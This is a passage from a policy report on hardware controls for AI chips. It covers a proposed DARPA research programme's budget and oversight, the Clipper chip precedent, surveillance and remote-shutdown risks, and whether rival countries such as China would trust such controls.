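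The ARC-V project, which is developing a hardened processor chiplet, is a closer comparison. 3D InCites puts the whole programme at $12.5 million, and the ARC-V team started with an existing processor design and an existing security product. A team with $10.5 million could not expect to develop both a similar chiplet and an enclosure. GUARD received only $4.8 million in its initial award, but it does not have to seal a data-centre GPU.

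IFP's budget can also be compared with that of DARPA's SHIELD programme. The SHIELD contracts and option described earlier total $30.5 million, not adjusted for inflation, and the programme brought its identity tags to TRL 6. The tags did not have to handle an AI chip's data, carry away its heat or stop it from working. IFP aims to do more for about the same money, although its researchers could start with Nvidia's existing security features.

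The budget could not pay for a new AI chip, since developing an advanced commercial one can cost up to a billion dollars. The teams would have to buy standard GPUs and build the guarantee processor from existing parts, such as the FPGAs the SSITH teams used. FPGAs are generally slower than chips designed for one task, so a prototype might miss the 2 per cent slowdown target even if a finished product could meet it. The manager would have to decide in advance whether to accept a calculation of how much faster a custom chip would be.

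Staff would take up much of the budget. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, a $3 million award pays for ten engineers for a year and leaves nothing for equipment. Each team needs experts in chip design, cooling, firmware and physical security. The Commons could reduce design costs, because one of its first projects gives members shared access to commercial chip-design software.

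$30 million is a reasonable budget for building two prototypes and making a serious attempt to break them, but it is probably too little for a system that is ready for manufacturers to copy. The plan also includes no money for delays or for a test in a large data centre, where faults may appear that never occur with a few GPUs. If the first year went well, DARPA might do better to raise the budget for years two and three.

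### Open and classified research

DARPA allows the kind of open work that IFP wants if it classes the research as *fundamental*. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, its awards for such research have no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements. DARPA restricts other work, for instance to protect details of how military systems perform.

The manager could not assume that a project would count as fundamental research. Under the Multi X Office's call, applicants can argue that their research is fundamental, but the government decides. A project's status can also change while it is under way. Research on how an enclosure detects drilling might count as fundamental at first, but become restricted once the team builds a version for a military computer.

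An agency can share research openly while limiting who takes part. DARPA describes its AI Forge projects as fundamental research and prefers to share the results under open-source licences, but it expects to allow only US citizens and permanent residents to be lead researchers or other key staff. A similar rule for research on hardware controls would exclude some of the people best able to find flaws.

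Classified work has advantages too. A published attack could help the owners of smuggled chips, and a manufacturer cannot fix a flaw in circuits it has already sold. Intelligence agencies would also refuse to reveal their best methods in an open programme. However, most engineers at chip companies have no security clearance, so they could not read a classified report on their own product.

A sensible programme would publish the design, the specifications and the rules of the tests. The test team would tell the manufacturer about any attack it found on current chips and publish the details after a delay, as security researchers often do. A small classified team would also attack the final prototypes. It would report which part had failed and roughly what the attack would cost a state, without revealing the method.

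Under this arrangement, the programme could still spend money finding flaws that the designers can't fix. If the classified team found that power measurements revealed a key, the designers might need to see those measurements to fix the problem but not be allowed to. The manager should therefore decide before the first test what the classified team may tell the designers.

### Getting chip makers to adopt the results

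A programme is most likely to fail at adoption. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) looked at a random sample of ten programmes and found two main reasons for successful handovers, which were customer demand and DARPA's lasting interest in the research field. Both were generally clear when a programme started. Hardware controls fit DARPA's long interest in chip security, but there is little commercial demand for them.

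GAO recommended that DARPA regularly review each programme's plan for handing over its results. The Department of Defense thought its existing methods were good enough, and GAO closed the recommendation in 2018 without any action. DARPA has since offered more business help. It can place an entrepreneur in a research team for a year or more and introduce the team to investors. This would help a start-up with a product that customers want, but it would be less useful for a licence check that customers would pay to avoid.

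The programme would be more likely to succeed if the same hardware also did something customers value, such as protecting AI models from theft. A team could sell this protection first and add checks on the chip's use later. But companies might adopt the protection and leave out the parts that restrict the chip's owner.

Companies also need to take part early. In the illustrative plan, DARPA could require each team to find, before the second year begins, a chip designer, server manufacturer or cloud company willing to test its prototype. A cloud company might agree more readily than Nvidia, because it could use the device to reassure its own customers. But a cloud company could not build the control into the GPU. Getting a new feature into a commercial chip can also be slow, even with a chip designer's help. CHERI had Arm's support and still took 13 years to reach a commercial processor design.

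According to DARPA, the Multi X Office may consider whether applicants plan to pass their technology to foreign governments or foreign-owned companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, so almost any realistic plan to adopt hardware controls would involve a foreign company. A call for research on these controls would need to explicitly allow such transfers.

A government customer would also have to prepare early. The military offices that take over DARPA's cyber research must budget three years ahead, often before the technology exists. On a similar schedule, the Commerce Department would need to plan in early 2027 for a prototype due in early 2030. Promising easier export licences for chips that pass the programme's tests would cost the department less than buying the chips.

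If no company had agreed to try a prototype by the end of the first year, DARPA would have good reason to change the programme, for example by spending less on new designs and more on testing attacks on chips already on sale. Commerce could use the results when writing its tracking rules, and Nvidia would have a reason to fix any flaws they revealed, whether or not it adopted a guarantee processor.

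## Who would oversee the research, and what would prevent abuse of the controls?

Several US bodies oversee defence research, but none is responsible for preventing abuse of chip controls. Auditors of a DARPA programme check whether the agency spent its money lawfully and well. Once a control is in use, someone also has to monitor who can locate or stop a chip, and on what grounds.

### Oversight of the research

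Congress has the most power over a DARPA programme because it can refuse to fund it. But a $30 million programme might take up only a few lines in DARPA's annual budget documents, so members could easily miss it.

In 2003, under public pressure, Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal data. The Department of Defense's inspector general concluded that year that DARPA should have paid more attention to how the government might abuse the technology. However, some of the research continued in the intelligence agencies under a classified part of the budget.

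For the most secret programmes, the Secretary of Defense can limit the details to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. These members cannot easily consult outside engineers. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon are also poor at the moment. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between them.

Congress also divides responsibility. The Armed Services committees would oversee DARPA's research, while the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees oversee export controls. The members who approved an enclosure for military computers might have little say if the Commerce Department later required it on commercial chips.

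GAO can audit a programme and publish its findings, but it can only make recommendations, and the Department of Defense rejected its 2015 advice on handovers. GAO also has less assured access to company records under other transaction agreements. For prototype agreements, the law has generally guaranteed access only when payments exceed $5 million, with exemptions for some companies that are new to government work. The $3 million first-year awards in the illustrative plan would fall below that threshold unless the agreements also covered the later phases.

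The inspector general can investigate fraud and abuse and hear from whistleblowers. The Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation that touches on intelligence or certain other sensitive matters, but Congress must then be told. The office's independence also depends on the president, who dismissed the department's inspector general in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others.

Senior DARPA officials review a programme before it starts and at its milestones. One of the Heilmeier questions is about risks, but a programme manager can answer it by discussing only the risk that the research fails. DARPA has also brought in outside advisers on ethical, legal and societal questions. They can suggest changes before a design is built, such as making a location check less precise, but the programme manager does not have to accept them. Advisers on classified work need security clearances,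 which rules out many of the most likely critics.

### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried before to build a control for its own use into commercial chips. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) is a first-hand account of one such attempt, the Clipper chip, by the researcher who found its best-known flaw.

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and AT&T agreed to use it. The government announced Clipper in April 1993. The chip encrypted calls with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack, and the government kept a copy of each chip's own key, an arrangement called *key escrow*.

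Before two Clipper chips could communicate, they had to exchange a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It had three parts:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key (80 bits)
- a checksum, which the receiving chip used to test whether the block was valid (16 bits)

The chip then encrypted the whole block with a *family key* that all the chips shared. To listen to a call, police would record it, decrypt the block with the family key and read the serial number. They would send the number to two government agencies, which each held one share of that chip's key. Combining the shares gave the chip's key, which decrypted the key for the conversation.

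Either agency, or anyone else with only one share, would have to guess every bit of the key. One share was a random string of bits. The other had the same bit wherever the key had a 0 and the opposite bit wherever the key had a 1. For example, if the key began 1011 and the random share began 0110, the other share began 1101.

A receiving chip did not have the other chip's key, so it could not check whether the block contained a usable conversation key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore have a computer feed random blocks to a chip until it accepted one, which would take about 65,000 tries on average. The user would then have strong encryption that worked with other Clipper devices, while the police would recover nothing useful. Blaze found this weakness in 1994 by experimenting with a related NSA device that the agency had given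 him.

The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes another trick, in which a caller sends someone else's valid block and the police blame that person. Even someone who really had made the call could claim to be a victim of this trick, so the evidence would be weak in court. An AI chip with a stolen key raises a similar problem, because the records would point to the chip's original owner.

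Opponents of chip controls often cite the Clipper chip, which had a flaw that let users bypass its back door. Clipper is therefore also a precedent for the main technical problem with hardware controls, which is that the device's owner may be able to defeat them. Some opponents misdescribe the flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* claims that it allowed unauthorised access through the back door, but it did not let strangers listen to users' calls.

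NIST (1994) defended the chip after the flaw became public, saying that the "basic design objective" had been met and that private companies could choose whether to use the technology.

AT&T was the only company to make a full product with Clipper, and the government had promised to buy a significant number at more than $1,000 each. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. The growing database of keys would have attracted spies. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost. Criminals had no reason to choose a system that the government had announced it could read. After several attempts to revive the idea, the government gave up by the end of the 1990s and relaxed its export rules on encryption.

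Later figures suggest that officials had also overestimated the need. In 2010, investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They had found other ways to get it, often through the computers where people kept the unencrypted data.

### What current proposals share with Clipper

| Feature of Clipper | Its effect | Proposals for AI chips |
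|---|---|---|
| Secret cipher and checks | Outsiders could not examine the whole design | Most proposals favour open designs, but current GPUs and the best enclosures are largely secret |
| Government copies of every chip's key | One theft could expose many users | Location checks and licences do not need such copies |
| Weak test of compliance | Users could evade the control | Still unsolved for hostile owners |
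| Easier export as a reward | Companies had a reason to accept an unpopular feature | CNAS suggests a similar reward |
| Cheap substitutes | Buyers could ignore the chip | Leading AI chips have few substitutes |

The biggest improvement over Clipper is O'Gara and colleagues' recommendation that each chip generate its own pair of keys and that a registry store only the public one. Someone who stole the registry could not impersonate any chip. Clipper could not have worked this way, because its purpose was to let the government read private messages.

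The last row of the table is less reassuring. Clipper failed largely because nobody had to buy it. A company that needs the fastest AI chips has few other suppliers to turn to, so a badly designed control could survive for years. The market offers less protection than in the 1990s, so legal limits matter more.

### Surveillance

A control that reports on chips also reveals information about the people who use them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a government could use this information to watch the public or suppress lawful activity. Companies would also worry about trade secrets. If the information leaked, developers could learn of rivals' breakthroughs and race harder. But governments already have tools for digital surveillance, such as facial recognition, and the researchers think it is unclear how much hardware-enabled mechanisms would add.

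One safeguard is to report as little as possible. Longview Philanthropy wants location checks to identify the country but keep the chip's exact position private. Timing a chip's replies happens to provide some of this privacy, because the method is too imprecise to identify a building. However, whoever runs the checks may also know who bought the chip and where it was supposed to go.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that it protects privacy. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. Having companies carry out the checks does not limit what the Commerce Department may collect, and the June version of the act would have let the department record the location and current user of every exported chip.

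A stronger safeguard is to enforce the rules inside the machine, so that no data has to leave it. A guarantee processor is meant to work this way, but nobody has demonstrated a complete one. It would not need to report on its owner, but it would have to be able to stop the owner's work, which creates a different danger.

### Remote shutdown

Nvidia objects most strongly to this power. Its article *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. The company was also reassuring foreign buyers. It published the article in August 2025, a week after the Chinese government summoned it over US tracking proposals (Taipei Times, 2025).

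NVIDIA does accept monitoring software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". Under its later policy, however, that consent is less free for an overseas neocloud that must install Fleet Intelligence to be a customer.

Nvidia's argument is strongest against hidden controls. Most proposed HEMs would be disclosed to the chip's owner, and CNAS explicitly rejects secret monitoring and back doors. But officials can abuse disclosed controls too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that shutting down chips used in health care or critical infrastructure could endanger lives if the surrounding systems had no backup.

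The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody should read the act as requiring them. Representative Foster's planned licensing bill would make kill switches much more likely.

Expiry dates offer some protection against abuse. Under offline licensing, the authority can refuse to renew a licence but cannot cancel a current one, so an owner who has just renewed a 90-day licence has 90 days to appeal to a court or to Congress. A seven-day licence would leave at most a week. Slowing an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it would also reduce the harm from a mistake. Commercial products show that expiring licences work with ordinary customers, but nobody has tested them as a protection against a government that wants to cut someone off.

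The legal power to use a control could also expire. O'Gara and colleagues recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year, and Congress could write an end date into the law, although the hardware would remain after that date. CNAS considers it an advantage that governments could install the security features now and leave them unused until a threat appears. This would save years in an emergency, but it would also leave a future government with a powerful tool whose use nobody had debated. Designers could make the control switch itself off permanently unless several parties renewed it, but then the owner of a smuggled chip could wait for the control to expire.

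### New openings for attackers

Any control adds something that hackers can attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that chips sold abroad are also sold in the United States and allied countries. A flaw in a location feature could reveal where sensitive government and military systems are, and a flaw in a shutdown feature could disable them. Old chips might keep the flaw long after the rules changed. The group concludes that "policymakers should think twice before mandating intentional vulnerabilities in technology".

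The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) adds the commercial objection that unproven features risk "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Civil-liberties groups were prominent in the campaign against Clipper, but public criticism of AI chip controls has come mainly from companies and cybersecurity specialists. As a result, the debate has focused more on hacking and lost sales than on the rights of people whose work depends on the chips.

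The danger varies with the control, so treating all HEMs as kill switches exaggerates the risk of the simplest ones. A basic location check only has to send a signed reply. Someone who broke it might learn or fake a chip's position, but would not automatically be able to stop the chip. A licence check or guarantee processor is designed to be able to stop it.

Published designs and independent tests are the main safeguards against abuse, and the Clipper chip provides good evidence for both. In 1993 a panel of outside cryptographers examined the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and found no significant weakness. The panel's review of the cipher did not reveal a problem with the checksum, which one researcher found once he had a device to experiment on. Testers therefore need access to the whole control, including the part that makes users comply.

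Full openness is harder with a commercial chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing how the mechanism works but keeping the rest of the chip's design secret to protect the manufacturer. Outsiders could then check the mechanism, but not whether another part of the chip could bypass it. Longview Philanthropy considers hidden access a significant barrier to trust, but offered to fund only surveys and position papers on the problem, not work on detecting it.

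CNAS proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body, run teams that attack the controls and pay outsiders to find flaws in them. DARPA's SSITH contest showed that such testing can expose serious software flaws before manufacture. No sealed AI chip has had a comparable public test. Even a good result would not prove that a chip has no back door, because a skilled designer can make a deliberate weakness look like an accident or hide it where testers don't look.

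### Control of the keys

Whoever holds the signing key for a licensing system can decide which companies may use their chips. Anyone who stole the key would have the same power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the key holder would be a target even if it never misused its position.

Designers can divide this power among several key holders, as flexHEG would for updates. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance each year of hacking or bribing any one holder. If five of seven holders must sign, and their risks are independent, the attacker's yearly chance of getting enough keys falls to about one in 166,000. The system would also keep working if any two holders lost their keys. Clipper needed records from both of its agencies, so losing either set would have locked the police out.

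Organisations already divide important keys this way. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, splits the means of recovering one of the internet's central security keys among seven people, any five of whom can recover it together. No AI chip yet accepts or rejects a rule based on whether enough keyholders have approved it.

The calculation depends on the holders being independent. The US government split Clipper's keys between NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and a Treasury office. Both answered to the president, so a single order could have reunited the shares. Seven agencies of one government would have the same weakness. A court, a manufacturer and an independent non-profit would be harder to pressure together, but slower to approve an urgent update.

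Splitting the new keys among several holders would not remove the power manufacturers already have to sign firmware updates. A government that could compel a chip's maker to sign an update might get around the other key holders. To prevent this, the chip would have to require several signatures for any firmware that could affect the control.

### The funder's conflict of interest

The Department of Defense would be an unusual sponsor because it also uses a great deal of AI. It has good reason to oppose back doors, since an enemy might find one in the department's own chips, but it also has good reason to want those chips exempted from the controls. O'Gara and colleagues note that computing hardware is already a major target for espionage and that reports on military chips could reveal especially sensitive secrets. They nevertheless think the controls would presumably have to cover government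 and military chips to reduce the risk of misuse.

Exempting military chips would matter little for export controls, which cover chips sold abroad, but it could let the largest military projects exceed a limit on the size of training runs that binds everyone else. It would also weaken the department's reason to keep the controls safe, since a flaw would no longer threaten its own machines. As a compromise, military chips could contain the same hardware but have cleared inspectors check them. Congress could require the department to report how many chips it had exempted and why.

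The research could also be compromised, because a defence or intelligence agency that found a flaw might prefer to keep it for spying on other countries instead of telling the manufacturer. The NSA faced this kind of conflict over Clipper, because it was designing one chip to provide both security for the public and access for the government.

Giving the finished control to a civilian body would separate the operator from the funder. CNAS recommended in January 2024 that NIST lead work to add governance features to AI chips, with staff from the intelligence agencies and several departments, including Defense. But NIST managed the Clipper chip programme, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, and its role did not reassure people who distrusted the NSA's secret design. A civilian operator would need its own engineers, access to the full design and the power to reject it.

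The operator of a chip control would also need to publish how it used the control. US courts already publish yearly figures on wiretaps, which Blaze used to show that encryption had rarely hindered the police. The operator could likewise report the number of licences it refused, the chips it stopped by mistake and the smuggling cases it solved. Outsiders could then judge whether the control was still worth its risks.

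## Would other countries accept controls that a rival's military had paid for?

A country that buys American AI chips may have to accept a hardware control as a condition of the sale. Even if the buyer resents the control, it still works if the buyer cannot defeat it. Rival governments could also choose to put controls on their own chips, so that each could check whether the other was keeping an agreement on AI. Both sides would then have to trust the hardware, which is harder if one side's defence ministry paid for it.

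### Export conditions and mutual agreements

With an export control, the seller's government needs to know that the chip's owner has not tampered with it. Under an agreement between rivals, each country would own some of the chips and rely on the controls in the other country's chips. China would need to know that the United States could not defeat the controls on American-owned chips, and that the controls on Chinese-owned chips did not give the United States a hidden way to spy on them or shut them down. The United States would have the same worries about China.

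*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is the last part of the flexHEG study that ARIA commissioned. Aarne and Petrie accept that one country can enforce its own export controls without other countries trusting the mechanism, but they think openness about what it does would still help sales. For agreements between rivals, they propose an international body to set a hardware standard, oversee production, register chips and data centres, and decide which chips the agreement covers. Intelligence agencies would also keep looking for cheating, as they do with nuclear weapons.

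Even trusted hardware only reports on the chips that contain it. A government could build a secret data centre with older chips, or divert new ones and claim they had gone missing. A control that enforces rules would still work in a missing chip, but a country would give up more by accepting it, because it could not simply stop cooperating.

An export control could be a step towards an agreement. O'Gara and colleagues argue that regulators would have less need to keep chips out of rival countries if they could reliably monitor what the chips were doing. But they concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls. They think it more feasible that hardware checks would keep governments from extending the controls to more countries. They also describe the rules for large-scale AI as "agreed by democratic nations", which leaves China's role in writing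 them unclear.

### China's reaction to tracking proposals

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had just received US permission to resume selling the chip in China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a back door.

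Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and repeated the denial in its August article against kill switches. Outsiders could not fully verify the denial because they cannot examine the whole design of an Nvidia GPU.

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Beijing also wanted to support its own chip industry, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of back doors mattered. The Chip Security Act was still a bill at the time, which shows that a proposal can provoke suspicion, or provide a pretext, before any control exists.

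In 2026 China's public objections have mostly been to US export restrictions in general. Chow reported its protest in July against the chip measures proposed for the NDAA. In November, after the US Commerce Department required licences for chip exports to five more countries, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

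Both ministries accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries, though neither mentioned back doors. They could make the same complaint about American location checks on a data centre in Malaysia, but it would not apply to checks that China had agreed to.

### The risk of losing buyers to Chinese chips

Opponents of tracking argue that it will drive customers to Chinese suppliers. But in June 2026 three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would increase chip sales, speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026), which summarised an NBC report. The three companies develop location technology and would profit from a mandate, though the chip companies that oppose tracking also have money at stake.

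China's recent purchases offer the opponents some support. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200 in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. But the US conditions for H200 sales mostly concern the exporter's conduct, so tracking features are unlikely to be the main reason for weak demand.

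Other evidence suggests that China still wants Nvidia's chips. At a foreign ministry briefing on 9 November, a journalist cited a Reuters report that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland, and that China was approving them. Meng (2026), on the Chinese news site iFeng, reports that the spokesman neither confirmed nor denied this. A shipment of 600,000 would be more chips than Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. The smuggling shows that many Chinese buyers preferred Nvidia's chips even when they were illegal to import.

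Buyers in other countries have few alternatives to American chips for now. In his analysis of China's chip shortage, McGuire estimated the combined computing power of Huawei's AI chips at a few per cent of Nvidia's, and Chinese customers want most of Huawei's chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". American companies are therefore unlikely to lose many sales over a simple location check in the next year or two.

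The risk is greater for controls that could stop a chip from working, because buyers have more reason to fear them and because they will take longer to develop. A DARPA programme starting in 2027 might lead to chips with such controls between 2031 and 2034, by which time China may have more chips to export. Customers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might then accept a slower Chinese chip that Washington could not switch off, although they would have to trust Beijing instead.

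### Project VELA

The United States has paid for verification research from its defence budget before. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to discuss how to verify a nuclear test ban. They concluded that about 180 monitoring posts around the world could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Data from American tests soon suggested that such explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. In 1959 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large increase in seismology research, then a small and poorly funded field.

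The government gave the work to ARPA (now DARPA) under the name Project VELA. One part, VELA Uniform, dealt with underground explosions, and the others developed satellites and ground instruments to detect tests in the atmosphere and in space. VELA Uniform alone cost roughly $250 million by the early 1970s, or around $2 billion in today's money. IFP's proposed programme on hardware controls would cost $30 million.

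Before VELA, seismic stations used different instruments and clocks, so scientists struggled to compare their records. ARPA paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which put identical equipment in about 120 stations in some 60 countries during the 1960s. Each station recorded short and long waves in three directions. This helped researchers tell earthquakes from explosions, because when the two produce equally strong short waves, the earthquake usually produces stronger long waves along the Earth's surface.

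Local universities and observatories ran most of the stations. They lent their records to an American data centre, which copied them onto film and sold the copies cheaply to researchers anywhere. The host countries gained modern equipment and better data on their own earthquakes. Scientists used the records to help establish the theory of plate tectonics. The Soviet Union and China did not join the network, but their scientists could read the published research and test its methods with their own instruments.

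The science took a long time to lead to a verified treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site to compare methods. The 1974 treaty came into force in 1990, 31 years after VELA began.

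The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not come into force, but its monitoring system is operating. The system is designed to have 170 seismic stations. One of them uses a large array in Norway that ARPA helped build around 1970. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

VELA shows that other countries can use research paid for by a rival's military if the results are public and independently checkable. VELA also had an explicit treaty purpose, as a programme on mutually accepted chip controls would. But the comparison fails because VELA's sensors could detect a Soviet test from outside the Soviet Union, so Moscow did not have to accept an American device. Any country could build its own seismometer, and a seismometer in Norway could not stop a Soviet test. A chip control sits inside the object it checks, where the owner can attack it and a dishonest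 designer can hide something in it.

A later plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to put seismic stations on each other's territory faced much the same problem. During test-ban talks in the late 1970s, the United States wanted proof that the Soviet Union had not altered the readings, while the Soviet Union needed to know that the stations were not transmitting other secrets. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on stations that would attach a cryptographic code to unencrypted data, so that the host could read the data but not change it undetected. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there, found that such a code could itself conceal a message. A chip's signed reports could have the same flaw, so designers would have to rule it out.

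### Joint development and published designs

Aarne and Petrie doubt that a rival would rely on existing commercial security features for long, partly because chip companies hurry to release new products. Open designs such as Caliptra would be a better start, but a published design can still contain a deliberate weakness. People have suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Such weaknesses could be even harder to find in a physical enclosure, because engineers cannot check one mathematically as they can some software.

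Rivals could design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. This would be particularly useful for the enclosure. DARPA would be an awkward host, since it expects to exclude most foreigners from key roles in its AI Forge programme. It could instead publish research on sensors and cooling, which a joint team could test before deciding whether to use it.

If the rivals could not work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would then be useless unless the other had a matching one. Third countries could therefore also trust the device if they believed the two sides were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the controls from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, or from $2,000 to $4,000 for a $40,000 chip.

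Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the processors. They could put one country's enclosure inside the other's. Or each could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would have a strong reason to make them hard to open. Exchanging guarantee processors in the same way would be dangerous, because a hidden flaw could let the maker restrict its rival's chips.

Publishing the software would help owners check updates. Under the first flexHEG proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), owners could build the firmware themselves from public code and so know what they were installing. But they could not tell from a published design whether the factory had followed it.

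### Inspecting samples

To check the finished hardware, Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of about one device in 1,000. Inspectors would feed the devices unusual inputs, check that tampering disables them, and compare detailed images of the chips with the design. Full imaging usually destroys a chip, because the inspectors have to remove it layer by layer. The chance of finding at least one altered device is:

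chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share sampled)^(number of altered devices)

| Altered devices | Chance of detection, 1 in 1,000 sampled | Chance of detection, 1 in 100 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

If chips cost $40,000 each and inspectors destroy every chip they sample, sampling one in 1,000 adds about $40 to the cost of each chip, and sampling one in 100 adds about $400, excluding laboratory work. Either rate is good enough to catch a government altering thousands of chips for a secret training run, but offers little protection against a spy who needs only one altered device to steal a model. This also assumes that inspectors recognise an alteration when they see one.

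Aarne and Petrie would add other safeguards during production. Observers from each side would work in the factories, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the processors. Customers would receive devices at random, so that nobody could steer an altered batch to a particular buyer. These safeguards could be harder to arrange politically than technically, because Taiwan might not welcome Chinese inspectors in TSMC's factories, and China might not want American inspectors in its own.

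### Checks outside the chip

Ansari argues that a treaty needs hardware that reveals tampering, not hardware that nobody can break. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material rather than physically prevent it. Evidence from outside the chips could support such inspections. Other countries can look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect.

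Power monitoring works best for the largest projects. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which could easily go unnoticed. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips could draw 120 megawatts for the chips alone, 800 times as much. But electricity use does not show whether a data centre is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

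Outside checks are the closest equivalent to VELA's seismometers. Each country could use its own sensors, so it would matter much less who had paid for the research. The sensors could find undeclared data centres, while guarantee processors or inspectors checked activity in declared ones. A defence agency that wants its work to support a treaty would find it easier to start with outside sensors than with a device that a rival must install.

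### The US-China contacts of autumn 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention checking chips, inspecting data centres or limiting training. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

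Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement's scope is uncertain because he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major military operations.

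This promise would be particularly hard to verify with chip controls. Aarne and Petrie consider whether a guarantee processor in a drone could prove that the drone needs human approval to act. Engineers would have to turn that requirement into a rule that a processor can check. They would also have to stop the drone's owner from replacing the chip when a war began, and let the rival inspect the drone without learning its other secrets. None of these problems has a proven solution, and controls on data-centre chips would not solve them.

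The dialogue could start with something smaller. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a few trusted devices could run safety tests on finished AI models, so that a developer could prove the results to a foreign government without handing over the model. Neither country would have to put controls on all its chips, and a flaw in the devices would do much less harm. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
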